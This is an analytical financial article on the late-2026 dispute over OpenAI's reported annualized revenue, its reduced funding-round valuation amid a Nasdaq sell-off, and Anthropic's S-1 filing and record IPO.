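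The growth rates were about right, but the starting point was wrong. OpenAI told investors that annualized revenue had grown 77% during the quarter, and 107% in its enterprise business, according to *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026). Growth of 77% to $50 billion implies about $28 billion at the end of June, while the numbers in the Axios report imply about $41 billion.

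*OpenAI revenue gap came from 'OpenAI's own investors'* (Dina, 2026) collects competing explanations for the $70 billion figure. The Financial Times attributed it to "attempts by OpenAI's own investors to produce a direct comparison" with Anthropic. A source familiar with the documents told CNN that the number had not come from OpenAI. The Information reported that one unnamed investor had estimated it after Friar said annualized revenue had grown 70% between the end of June and the end of September. Reuters instead reported, in a story reprinted by KSL as *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, that OpenAI itself had indicated to investors "at a separate event" that the September figure was approaching $70 billion.

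The Information's version is the easiest to check. The Information and Bloomberg had earlier reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue had passed $40 billion by mid-August. Adding 70% to that gives $68 billion, which matches CNBC's figure. But this counts some growth twice, because Friar's 70% was measured from the end of June and the August figure already included six weeks of that growth.

The $40 billion also included money that OpenAI no longer received, a person with knowledge of the figure told The Information. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models to its Azure cloud customers, and OpenAI got a cut of those sales until around April, when the two companies changed their agreement. In the October documents, OpenAI put its annualized revenue at the end of July at about $30 billion, according to *相差200亿！OpenAI营收被爆巨大预期差*, a report by 鲍 for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. The Azure money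 probably explains only part of the difference. In 2024 it made up 5% of OpenAI's annualized revenue, The Information reported at the time, and the same proportion of $40 billion would be $2 billion. Two weeks of fast growth in August could explain some of the rest.

Reuters and The Information may have been describing the same event. If Friar gave investors a growth rate without the revenue it applied to, one listener could say that OpenAI had "indicated" almost $70 billion, and another that an investor had calculated that figure. But the people who said OpenAI was not to blame may have been close to the company, which had good reason to blame someone else. OpenAI gave no public explanation. It declined to comment to Bloomberg, did not respond to Reuters and, according to The Information, did not dispute the earlier figures.

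OpenAI's later results support the lower figure of $50 billion a year. On 10 November the company told investors that third-quarter revenue had reached $10 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). At a rate of $70 billion a year, September alone would have brought in $5.8 billion, leaving $4.2 billion for July and August, or $2.1 billion a month. That is less than the monthly average of about $2.2 billion in the second quarter, when revenue was $6.7 billion. At $50 billion a year, September would have brought in about $4.2 billion, leaving a more plausible $2.9 billion a month for July and August.

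### Gross and net revenue

Several sources said the two figures were different ways of counting the same business. After the Financial Times report, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) drew on the accounting professor Francine McKenna to explain the difference with a $100 sale. When a customer pays a cloud company $100 for an AI service, Anthropic's method lets it record the full $100 as gross revenue and list the cloud company's cut as an expense. For certain partner sales, OpenAI records only its own share, which is net revenue.

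The effect of the choice depends on the size of the partner's cut. Anthropic's cloud partners keep about $16 of every $100, according to a Reuters analysis. The second column uses an invented cut of $80 for comparison.

| A $100 sale through a cloud partner | Partner keeps $16 | Partner keeps $80 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, gross method | $100 | $100 |
| Partner's cut, listed as an expense | $16 | $80 |
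| Revenue, net method | $84 | $20 |
| Money left for the AI company under either method | $84 | $20 |

US accounting rules allow both methods, but which one applies depends on the company's role in the sale, including whether it controls the relationship with the customer and is responsible for delivering the product. Counting gross rather than net raises a company's reported sales and lowers its profit margin, but doesn't give it any more money.

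### Whether the method explains the gap

Switching to Anthropic's method would raise OpenAI's figure, but probably by much less than $20 billion. Cloud partners brought in half of Anthropic's revenue last year, so their 16% cut came to about 8% of the total. If OpenAI sold through partners to the same extent and on the same terms, $50 billion net would be about $54 billion gross. Even if it made every sale through partners, the gross figure would be just under $60 billion.

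The gap could be wider if OpenAI's partners keep most of what customers pay, or if OpenAI counts nothing from some of their sales, as may now be the case with Azure. An investor who added everything Azure customers pay Microsoft for OpenAI's models might reach $70 billion, but this would differ from Anthropic's method because Anthropic keeps roughly $84 of each $100 it counts, whereas OpenAI would be counting sales that no longer earned it anything. A source told CNBC that the higher figure counted gross revenue from OpenAI's partners. The news agency AFP, in Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*, gave Nvidia as an example of such a partner, which is odd because Nvidia mainly sells chips to OpenAI.

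The difference in method therefore probably explains a few billion dollars, and the wrong starting point explains most of the rest. The difference in method also doesn't explain why OpenAI was behind Anthropic. Subtracting an 8% partners' cut from Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion leaves $15.6 billion, which is still more than one and a half times OpenAI's $10 billion.

### What OpenAI told its investors

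The episode can be seen as a harmless misunderstanding. Investors who read OpenAI's documents had the right number at least three weeks before the 30 October deadline. OpenAI had given them net revenue, the more cautious measure, and the fast growth was real. On this view, the $70 billion figure would have misled newspaper readers and buyers of listed technology shares more than the funds in the round, which could question the company directly.

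A less charitable view is that OpenAI left a false number uncorrected because it was useful. The figure appeared on the day of the $1.4 trillion pitch and stood for nine days. US securities rules limit what a company can say in public while it prepares an IPO, but Altman gave a television interview on the day the figure appeared. On 9 October, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had told investors to expect at least $70 billion in annualized revenue by the end of the year. The same number was now circulating as both an estimate of current sales and a forecast, which must have added to the confusion.

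Annualized revenue is also easy to misunderstand, even when it is calculated correctly. A company can base it on the sales of a quarter, a month or a single day, and OpenAI declined to tell Fortune how it does the calculation, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). Multiplying third-quarter revenue by four gives $40 billion, a fifth less than OpenAI's figure for the end of September. Similarly, Friar's remark in November that the business had grown 70% from one quarter to the next fits the annualized figure, but third-quarter revenue was only about 50% higher than second-quarter revenue.

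In December, investors were still frustrated by how little they could see of OpenAI's underlying finances and worried about how quickly it was using up cash, according to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026). Landymore adds that investors have not forgotten the revenue episode, and takes it as fact that OpenAI had told them the higher number.

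The origin of the $70 billion figure is not settled, and none of the accounts describes a document in which OpenAI claimed it. A careless estimate by an investor is more likely than deception by OpenAI. OpenAI still bears some responsibility, because an investor with proper accounts would not have had to guess the company's sales from a growth rate.

### What the correction did to the valuation

Investors often judge the price of a fast-growing company by its revenue multiple, the valuation divided by annualized revenue.

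| Valuation | Annualized revenue | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| $730 billion (March) | $24 billion | 30 |
| $1.4 trillion | $70 billion | 20 |
| $1.4 trillion | $50 billion | 28 |
| $1.25 trillion | $50 billion | 25 |
| $1 trillion | $50 billion | 20 |

The correction to $50 billion of revenue removed almost all of the discount to the March price that OpenAI's September pitch had appeared to offer. An investor who had agreed to pay 20 times revenue, and kept to that multiple, would then have offered $1 trillion.

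OpenAI's valuation fell by 11%, much less than the 29% cut to its revenue figure. Perhaps few of the investors had relied on the $70 billion figure. They discussed a $1.2 trillion valuation in mid-September, two weeks before the Axios report, when the latest published figure was $40 billion, so they were already considering about 30 times reported revenue. The $70 billion may have helped to justify only the later increase to $1.4 trillion, and OpenAI gave up most of that increase two weeks after the correction. The timing is consistent with this explanation, though investors may have had other objections to the valuation.

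A revenue multiple does not account for growth. If OpenAI had reached $70 billion in annualized revenue by the end of December, as it forecast, the $1.4 trillion valuation would have been 20 times revenue, three months late. This required growth of 40% in a quarter, about half the rate of the previous quarter. But the Wall Street Journal reported in early December that annualized revenue was still roughly $50 billion at the end of November, about 20% below OpenAI's internal expectations. The Journal put part of the blame on the poor reception of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 model. OpenAI told Fortune that its advertising business was "scaling rapidly" and that annualized enterprise revenue had doubled in the third quarter, but that doubling came before the slowdown. On these numbers, the investors who paid in early November, whether or not they knew it, bought at 25 times revenue that had already stopped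 growing.

Revenue multiples also don't account for costs. Two companies with the same sales get the same value at a given multiple, even if one makes a profit and the other loses more than a dollar for each dollar of sales.

### The operating loss

OpenAI made an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the third quarter, according to the Financial Times report that Landymore cites. Its revenue was $10 billion, so it spent about $2.35 for every dollar it earned. An operating loss takes into account the costs of running the business, such as computing, research, staff and marketing, including costs that use no cash, such as paying employees in shares. It leaves out interest, taxes and changes in the value of investments.

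The Wall Street Journal, which had seen documents on the results, reported a smaller loss of $10.9 billion for the same quarter. OpenAI had adjusted this figure to exclude some costs. It has not published a breakdown, but stock-based pay, which companies exclude most often, probably accounts for much of the $2.6 billion difference. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, calls the $10.9 billion an operating loss without saying that it is adjusted, so the two numbers can look contradictory even though they measure different things.

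OpenAI lost $21 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, it lost almost two thirds of that amount. Zitron (2026), who had seen the audited accounts, reports a much larger 2025 loss of $38.5 billion, on spending of $34 billion, in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025*. A net loss can exceed total spending because, unlike an operating loss, it also includes charges from outside the running of the business.

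OpenAI's adjusted margin improved, from a loss of $1.50 for each dollar of revenue in the second quarter to a loss of $1.09 in the third. Its total loss still grew by $0.8 billion, because costs rose by about $4.1 billion and revenue by only $3.3 billion. Anthropic had an adjusted margin of 15% in the same quarter, which gave investors a reason to pay more for a dollar of its revenue than for a dollar of OpenAI's.

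OpenAI expects its cash burn to total almost $278 billion from 2026 to 2030, a Financial Times figure cited by 杨, in *报道：OpenAI年化经常性收入逼近700亿美元*.

### Share prices on 8 October

Shares in companies that supply AI data centers fell sharply on the day of the correction. The figures below come from Wheatley, except those for Nebius, Coherent and Applied Optoelectronics, which come from 鲍.

| Company | Business | Change on 8 October |
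|---|---|---|
| Applied Optoelectronics | Optical parts for data centers | –13% |
| Coherent | Optical parts for data centers | –9.6% |
| CoreWeave | Renting out AI chips | –8% |
| Nebius | Renting out AI chips | More than –7% |
| Oracle | Cloud computing and software | –5.5% |
| Intel | Chips | –5.3% |
| Super Micro Computer | Servers | Almost –5% |
| AMD and Broadcom | Chips | –4% each |
| Nvidia | Chips | –2.9% |

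杨 reported that Oracle's shares had risen as much as 8.2% on 29 September, when Axios published the $70 billion figure. Oracle has large contracts to supply OpenAI with computing, and OpenAI can pay for them only with the money it keeps from sales or raises from investors. The correction was therefore bad news for Oracle's shareholders even if the whole gap came from gross accounting, because OpenAI could never have used its partners' share of sales to pay Oracle.

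The optical companies fell further than Oracle, so traders seem to have worried about demand for data centers in general as well as OpenAI's ability to pay. AFP described annualized revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic as the clearest signal investors have of demand for AI.

SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest shareholders, has its main listing in Tokyo, where trading had ended hours before the Financial Times published, so its shares there could not react until 9 October. In the spring, after the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had missed internal targets for revenue and users, SoftBank fell 10%, Oracle 7.7% and CoreWeave 7.4%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI called the growth report clickbait*.

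The Nasdaq lost 1.25% on 8 October, its worst day since mid-August, while the broader S&P 500 lost 0.5%. Both opened lower before the Financial Times report and fell faster after it, so the correction explains only part of the day's decline.

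## The fall in the Nasdaq in October

On Tuesday 6 October, two days before the revenue correction, the Nasdaq Composite closed at a record 27,599.79, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher on tech momentum* (2026). The index covers nearly every share listed on the Nasdaq exchange and weights companies by market value, so a few very large technology companies drive most of its movements. On 30 October, the day of OpenAI's deadline, the index closed at 25,437, which was 7.8% below the record.

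### The decline week by week

| Week ending | Close | Change on the week | Below the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October | 27,366.17 | – | 0.8% |
| 16 October | 26,140.03 | –4.5% | 5.3% |
| 23 October | 25,955.34 | –0.7% | 6.0% |
| 30 October | 25,437.00 | –2.0% | 7.8% |

The Nasdaq's weekly closes fell three times in a row, losing 7.0% between 9 and 30 October, so "three-week decline" is accurate for weekly closes. The 7.8% fall covers 24 days because it is measured from the record high. The index rose on several days in between.

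On 9 October the index was still close to its peak and gained 0.6%, according to CP24's *Wall Street finishes its record-setting week with gains* (2026). More than half of the decline came in the following week, the index's worst since June. ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 10/16/2026* (2026) attributed the falls in chip shares to worries about how long the boom in data center construction would last. Inflation was also a problem that week. The index fell 1.9% on the Wednesday, when a report showed that prices were rising faster, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 10/14/2026* (2026).

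By 21 October the index had recovered to about 26,703. The next day, when news of OpenAI's lower price came out, it dropped 2.6%. ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 10/22/2026* (2026) attributed the drop to worries that high interest rates threatened the AI boom, and reported that most US stocks rose that day. The index gained 2.3% between Monday 26 and Wednesday 28 October, then lost 1.4% on Thursday and 2.9% on Friday.

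Some accounts of that Friday give a fall of 3.5%. The Composite was down that much at 3:05 p.m., according to KSL's *Wall Street drops to its worst day since June*, but recovered slightly before the close. The Nasdaq 100 is a separate index of about 100 large non-financial companies, so its change that day may not match either figure.

### The company results of late October

Alphabet, Google's parent company, published its third-quarter results on the evening of 28 October. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks fall as Alphabet tumble reignites AI spending worries* (2026) reported that revenue had grown 25% to $127.58 billion, less than analysts expected, and that profit had fallen. Fortune's *Alphabet's stock has worst day in over 20 years* (2026) reported that the company had spent more than $51 billion on property and equipment in the quarter. Its free cash flow was minus $9.07 billion, so its operations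 had brought in roughly $42 billion, and it had to cover the rest of the spending from savings or borrowing.

Alphabet's shares fell 12.6% on Thursday. It was their worst day since the company listed in 2004 and erased almost $500 billion of market value, the second-largest one-day loss for any US company, according to 凤凰网's *美股收盘* (2026). Microsoft's shares also slipped, although its cloud business, Azure, had grown 48%.

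Amazon and Intel reported results after the market closed that day. Amazon had spent $42.4 billion more than it took in over the previous 12 months, largely because of its investment in AI, KSL reported. Its online store sales were also growing at their slowest pace in three years, according to Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Falls Another 747 Points as Intel Is Way Outside*.

Intel forecast fourth-quarter revenue of $15 billion to $16 billion, below the $17.3 billion that analysts had expected. Its shares fell 28.6% on Friday, their worst day since 1974. Intel's chief executive blamed the personal computer market, so the forecast was not direct evidence about demand for AI, but other chip shares fell too. An index of chip companies lost 7.2% that day and more than 15% over the month, according to *Wall Street tumbles as AI spending concerns trigger tech selloff* (2026), a Reuters report in Times of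 Oman.

Alphabet and Amazon have large, profitable businesses that can pay for much of their data center construction. If investors were worried about cash burn at those companies, they had more reason to worry about OpenAI, which relied on outside money and was losing more than a dollar for each dollar of revenue. The wider economy was not the problem, since about 82% of the large companies that had reported by then had beaten profit forecasts.

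### Doubts about returns, or fear of less spending

Many analysts thought investors had begun to doubt that AI spending would pay off. Oliver Pursche of Wealthspire Advisors told Reuters that the week had been about whether AI would produce a positive return and how quickly. Jochen Stanzl of Consorsbank said investors were punishing companies for investments their cash flow did not cover, according to trend.at's *Nasdaq unter Druck* (2026). Joe Tigay of Equity Armor Investments wrote that AI investing was entering a "show me" phase.

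Others feared that the spending itself would slow. In The Straits Times' *Wall Street closes lower to end rocky week* (2026), Kristina Hooper of the investment firm Man Group said companies might invest less in data centers in 2027 than forecasts suggested. High interest rates could cause this because companies borrow to buy chips. Adam Turnquist of LPL Financial was concerned about both heavy AI spending and rising financing costs.

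Doubts about returns should most hurt the companies that pay for data centers, while fear of a slowdown should mainly hurt those that sell them chips and servers.

| | 29 October | 30 October |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | –12.6% | –1.4% |
| Amazon | –4.3% | –1.4% |
| Microsoft | –0.2% | –1.6% |
| Meta | +2.0% | –1.5% |
| Nvidia | –0.8% | –4.2% |
| AMD | –2.1% | –10.9% |
| Intel | –3.6% | –28.6% |
| Chip company index | –1.4% | –7.2% |

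Thursday's fall seems to reflect doubt about returns, concentrated on one company with disappointing results. On Friday, suppliers' shares fell much further than their customers', which fits fear of a slowdown better. Intel's forecast makes Friday's fall harder to interpret, because AMD also sells processors for personal computers. But Nvidia, which depends much less on that market, still fell 4.2%.

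Interest rates explain the Nasdaq's fall in the middle of October better than its fall at the end. The yield on ten-year US government bonds, which influences what companies pay to borrow, was about 5.12% on 20 October, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed on upbeat earnings* (2026). By 30 October it was 4.93%. Borrowing costs were easing partly because investors were moving money from shares into bonds as AI shares fell. They were still high, however, and earlier in the month the yield had reached its highest level since 2002.

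The two explanations are connected, because companies that earn too little from their data centers will eventually build fewer of them. Either one was bad for OpenAI's funding round, because OpenAI had to persuade investors that its own spending would pay off at a time when they could earn almost 5% a year on government bonds.

### How falling share prices reach a private round

A fall in the stock market affects OpenAI's funding only by changing what investors are willing or able to do.

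A fall in the Nasdaq can lower the price investors will pay for OpenAI's shares, because they value a private company partly by comparing it with listed ones. If they pay less for each dollar of revenue at Alphabet or Microsoft, they will usually want to pay less at OpenAI too. Listed prices also indicate how much OpenAI's shares might fetch in an IPO, which is how many of these investors hope to get their money back.

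This effect was probably small when OpenAI lowered its price. At the close on 21 October, the evening before the cut became public, the Nasdaq was 3.2% below its record. A 3.2% cut from $1.4 trillion would be about $45 billion, less than a third of the actual $150 billion reduction. Even this overstates the effect, because OpenAI had pitched the $1.4 trillion a week before the record, when the index was lower. But a broad index is a rough guide to one company, and investors who compared OpenAI mainly with chip or data center companies would have wanted a larger discount. None of the reports describes an investor making such a calculation.

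Falling share prices can also leave crossover investors, which buy both listed and private shares, with less room for private investments. Many limit how much of their money they put into holdings they cannot sell quickly. US mutual funds, for example, may not buy more once such holdings make up 15% of the fund.

A $10 billion fund with $1.4 billion in private companies and a 15% limit on such holdings could put another $100 million into OpenAI. If its listed shares then fell by 7.8%, the whole fund would be worth about $9.33 billion, and 15% of that is $1.4 billion. The fund could no longer invest in OpenAI, although it had not bought anything or changed its opinion of the company. A fund that mostly owned chip shares would have reached its limit sooner. Clients may also withdraw money after losses, which forces the fund to sell assets, usually listed shares, and raises the private proportion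 further.

EconoTimes' *AI Spending Concerns Push U.S. Tech Stocks Lower After Earnings Reports* (2026) cites a Guardian estimate that shares listed on Nasdaq had lost about $2 trillion in value since 1 October, about 67 times the $30 billion OpenAI first sought. Coatue, which helped lead the round, invests in both public and private companies, but there is no evidence that losses reduced its allocation or that any other fund in the round reached a limit.

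The fall also made listed shares a more attractive alternative to OpenAI's. On Friday an investor could buy shares in Alphabet, which develops its own AI models, for about 14% less than on Wednesday, while OpenAI's price had not changed since 22 October. OpenAI hurried to finish its fundraising before Anthropic listed, which suggests that it worried about such alternatives. None of the reports quotes an investor who bought listed shares instead.

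The only direct evidence is a Financial Times claim, which Dina summarizes, that some investors reduced their commitments as AI shares sold off. The claim links the two but leaves unclear which of these effects was at work. The Wall Street Journal reported OpenAI's shortfall in an article about a shortage of cheap money for building AI infrastructure, which points to financing conditions more generally.

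The timing of the fall is a further difficulty for this explanation. Investors had eight days to sign, and most of the fall in that period came on the last two. On the evening of 28 October the Nasdaq was only 0.6% lower than on the eve of OpenAI's price cut. A fund can lower its commitment in a day, but large funds tend to decide more slowly. Some investors may have been reacting to the losses of mid-October or to the sharp fall on the 22nd. Others may already have had doubts about OpenAI and used the sell-off as a reason to invest less.

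The same worries about AI spending could also have led investors both to sell Nvidia shares and to want less of OpenAI. In that case, the fall in the stock market did not cause the reductions, and both declines would have happened even if no fund had lost money it needed for the round.

### Comparing the price, the index and the target

OpenAI cut its asking price by 11% and the amount it sought by a third, while the Nasdaq fell by 7.8%. The cut in the asking price can reasonably be compared with the Nasdaq's fall, since both are price changes. The cut was somewhat larger, even though most investors in the round heard about it before the market's worst two days.

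OpenAI's cut of a third was a reduction in the amount of funding it sought, while the Nasdaq's fall was a drop in price. When demand weakens in a stock market, prices fall until buyers have taken all the shares on offer. OpenAI kept its price fixed after 22 October, so weaker demand could only reduce the amount it sold. The cut therefore does not mean that investors had lost four times as much confidence in OpenAI as in listed technology companies.

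If OpenAI's price had followed the index from the close on 22 October to the deadline, it would have fallen by another 2.2%, to about $1.22 trillion. Such a small discount would hardly have raised the missing $19 billion. If the stock market caused much of the shortfall, it probably made funds poorer or more cautious rather than making OpenAI look expensive next to listed companies.

### November and early December

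Investors who put off their decision soon saw lower prices. The S&P 500 did gain 2.5% in the week to 13 November, its first weekly rise since October, according to CNA's *Stocks fall but Wall Street notches a winning week* (2026). But it started to fall again before that week ended, and by 19 November, the day of Anthropic's IPO, it had fallen for six trading days in a row.

The Nasdaq fell much further the next day, losing 5.3%, while the S&P 500 lost 3.7% (Troise and Veiga, 2026, *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued*). This erased the Nasdaq's gains for the year, so it was no higher than its 2025 close of about 23,242 and at least 15.8% below its October record. That was about twice the decline at OpenAI's deadline. Troise and Veiga cite doubts about the value of AI companies and their heavy spending. They also point to the midterm elections, in which candidates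 who wanted to slow data center construction had won seats. Those results gave investors a political reason, as well as a financial one, to fear a slowdown in spending.

AI shares then recovered part of their losses. The Nasdaq reached 24,800.05 on 1 December (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December*, 2026). It slipped to 24,689.01 the next day, 2.9% below its level on 30 October, as investors moved money from technology into health care and other sectors (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues*, 2026). If OpenAI's reduced valuation had moved with the index since the close on 22 October, it would have been about $1.19 trillion by 2 December. OpenAI was still asking for $1.25 trillion, so investors who had waited had little reason to regret it.

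On 4 December the Nasdaq fell another 2.37%, according to The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026). Nvidia lost 7.8% after US lawmakers had questioned its chief executive, but investors were also reacting to the Wall Street Journal's report that OpenAI's revenue was almost 20% below its internal target. News about OpenAI had also helped to push the market down on 8 October. A disappointing revenue figure could therefore hurt OpenAI's fundraising both by putting investors off the company and by reducing the value of the other AI shares they owned.

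## Anthropic's stock market filing and the competition for investors

On Monday 26 October, four days before OpenAI's deadline, Anthropic published the S-1 for its IPO. Anthropic makes the Claude models and competes with OpenAI for customers, computing capacity and investors. Funds deciding that week whether to sign with OpenAI could now read several hundred pages about its closest rival. They could compare the two businesses but not yet their prices, because Anthropic had left its share price blank.

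### What the filing disclosed

Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about 13.5 times as much as a year earlier. Its operating loss was $693 million, about 4% of revenue. Without stock-based pay and non-cash charitable contributions, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of $1.6 billion.

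Anthropic's operations generated $3.9 billion in cash in the half-year, leaving about $3.45 billion after capital expenditure, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). The company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, by the count in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It needed outside money mostly for computing capacity that it had yet to pay for, while OpenAI needed it partly to cover running costs.

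Most headlines cited a net loss of $80.7 billion for the same six months. Of this, $72.4 billion was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. If a company borrows $100 through such notes and its share price then doubles, the notes are worth about $200 because they can be exchanged for shares of that value. The company records the extra $100 as a loss, although it has paid nobody. Anthropic's charge was large because its valuation had risen quickly. Other items outside the running of the business must account for about $7.7 billion more.

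Most of Anthropic's loss arose because investors had valued the company more highly, whereas OpenAI's valuation fell because investors thought it too high. The two events therefore have little in common, although *OpenAI Cuts $150 Billion Valuation as Anthropic Reports $80 Billion Loss* (Ishtiaque, 2026) treated both as possible signs that the AI boom was cracking.

A cautious investor would have worried more about the cost of computing. Tully counted seven contracts worth $630 billion, and Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of that amount, or $441 billion. A week after the first filing, Anthropic reported $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. The payments are spread over the next two decades, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1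 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers have made no such commitments to it and can leave at any time. OpenAI runs the same risk. Its reported commitments of more than $665 billion are smaller than Anthropic's, but its revenue is also smaller.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) left the number of shares and the price range blank on its cover, which is normal at this stage. The founders keep 50.1% of the votes on most matters through a single special share, while a trust elects most of the board.

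### The third quarter came a week later

The accounts in the October document ended at 30 June. Anthropic added the third quarter in an amendment on 2 November, so the 1,127% annual growth in quarterly revenue became official after OpenAI's deadline but before OpenAI's first close on 6 November. Some people accused Anthropic of hiding a weak quarter. Mowshowitz thought this unlikely, because the company had only 26 days to prepare the results to the standard an S-1 requires. In addition, Bloomberg had already reported third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion.

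The amendment gave investors some reasons for caution. Quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, when revenue was $17.0 billion. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, also noted that price cuts and discounts had reduced revenue growth by about $600 million.

Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It attributed the loss to $5.0 billion of computing capacity bought at short notice, which costs much more than capacity bought under long contracts, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

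Professional investors had already seen many of the figures. According to Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, Reuters reported on a draft of the prospectus on 29 September, the day OpenAI's $1.4 trillion pitch became public, including a 2025 net loss of $42 billion and $518 billion of computing costs. Ishtiaque also got the first-half loss from a draft, days before the public filing. The publication on 26 October therefore probably influenced investors less than its timing suggests. It did make the numbers official, and funds now knew that they would soon need cash for a very large IPO.

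### How Anthropic could draw money away from OpenAI

Coatue, a lead investor in OpenAI's round, and Sequoia Capital, which planned to join it, had both helped lead Anthropic's $65 billion round in May. A fund that already owned Anthropic shares might want to buy more in the IPO, or it might decide that it did not need a second large holding in an AI developer exposed to the same risks.

Anthropic's accounts were easier to trust than OpenAI's. Auditors had checked its results for 2025, though not those for 2026. The filing also contained facts that a private company would rarely publish. For example, five customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, and the company estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in 2026 came from customers it later found were breaking its usage policies. OpenAI, by contrast, chose most of what it showed prospective investors, who had recently seen a wrong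 figure for its revenue in the news.

Anthropic's shares would also be easier to sell, and investors usually pay less for shares they may have to hold until an IPO.

Tully wrote that investors expected Anthropic's IPO to raise about $100 billion, more than three times the $30 billion OpenAI first sought. Funds that apply for shares in an IPO don't know how many they will get, so they have to keep enough cash free for their whole order. OpenAI wanted payment on 6 November and Anthropic wanted it two weeks later, so a fund with $500 million to invest in AI that autumn could not safely promise all of it to both.

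However, the two companies were not drawing on a single pool of $100 billion. Mutual funds, pension funds and members of the public could buy Anthropic's shares in large numbers, and many of them would never have bought OpenAI's, either because of the rules on private sales or because they avoid shares they cannot sell. The effect on OpenAI depends on how much of the $81.3 billion Anthropic raised when it set its price came from investors who would otherwise have bought OpenAI's shares. A quarter of it would more than cover the $19 billion that OpenAI was short of its first target at the end of October, while 2% would make almost no difference. None of the reports estimates the proportion.

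There is little direct evidence that funds turned OpenAI down to save cash for Anthropic's IPO. OpenAI hurried to secure commitments before the IPO, but none of the reports names a fund that refused for this reason. Still, the need to save cash is a more convincing explanation for the events of 30 October than the accounts, because funds had known most of the figures for weeks, while Anthropic was about to seek their money.

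### How a rival's listing could help OpenAI

A successful IPO can also raise the value of similar companies. Anthropic's share price would be a much better guide to OpenAI's worth than that of Alphabet, which earns most of its money from other businesses. A high price for Anthropic's shares would help OpenAI justify its own valuation, and would suggest that OpenAI's backers could one day sell their shares at a good price. It would also show that the stock market can absorb an offering of this size, which was far from certain in a month when technology shares were falling.

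Funds that owned shares in both companies could reinvest their gains on Anthropic in OpenAI, but not quickly, because early shareholders normally have to agree not to sell for several months after an IPO.

All of these benefits depend on the IPO going well, and most would come only after it. The disadvantages for OpenAI came earlier, because funds had to plan for the offering before anyone knew how it would go. On 30 October, OpenAI was therefore competing with Anthropic for cash without any of the help a successful listing might bring, though that could change once Anthropic's shares were trading.

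### The price and the $119.5 billion

On 17 November Anthropic planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The next evening Anthropic (2026) announced that it and some existing shareholders were selling 980 million shares at $83 each. The sale raised $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. The IPO was the largest ever by initial proceeds, ahead of the $75 billion the rocket company SpaceX raised in June, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026).

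Some reports put the amount at more than $100 billion because they include shares sold outside the initial offering. Anthropic (2026) published the full breakdown when the sale closed on 20 November.

| Part of the sale | Shares | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Initial offering | 980 million | $81.3 billion |
| Extra shares bought by the banks | 147 million | $12.2 billion |
| Public offering in total | 1,127 million | $93.5 billion |
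| Private sale to seven technology companies | 313 million | $26.0 billion |
| Everything | 1,440 million | $119.5 billion |

Banks running an IPO can usually buy extra shares at the offer price if demand is strong, and Anthropic's banks bought all the extra shares they were allowed. *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026) gives a total of $107 billion, which matches the initial offering plus the private sale, excluding these extra shares. Existing shareholders received about $2 billion of the $119.5 billion, and Anthropic received the rest, before fees.

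The buyers in the private sale were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. Several of them supply Anthropic or the AI industry with chips or cloud services, much as OpenAI's biggest backers in March did. Microsoft and Nvidia had also invested in OpenAI's March round. The $26.0 billion from these seven companies was more than the $20 billion OpenAI was now seeking.

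### Above the range and below expectations

Reports differed on whether Anthropic's $83 share price was high or low. Krudy (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*, took the price as a sign of robust demand because it was 6% above the top of the published range. Pejic compared the resulting $1.5 trillion valuation with the $2 trillion that investors had expected earlier, a shortfall of a quarter.

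Both comparisons are correct, but the range was the easier test. If $83 a share corresponds to $1.5 trillion, the range of $70 to $78 corresponds to about $1.27 trillion to $1.41 trillion. Anthropic had therefore set its range well below the $1.8 trillion to $2.0 trillion that Tully had reported three weeks earlier, and below the $1.5 trillion that prospective investors were discussing in October. Companies and their banks often start low so they can raise the price later. The 19% increase in the number of shares is better evidence of demand, because Anthropic found buyers for more shares at a higher price.

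The bottom of the range put Anthropic's valuation only slightly above the $1.25 trillion OpenAI was asking, even though Anthropic had much higher revenue. For a few days in November, investors could consider buying part of Anthropic at that valuation.

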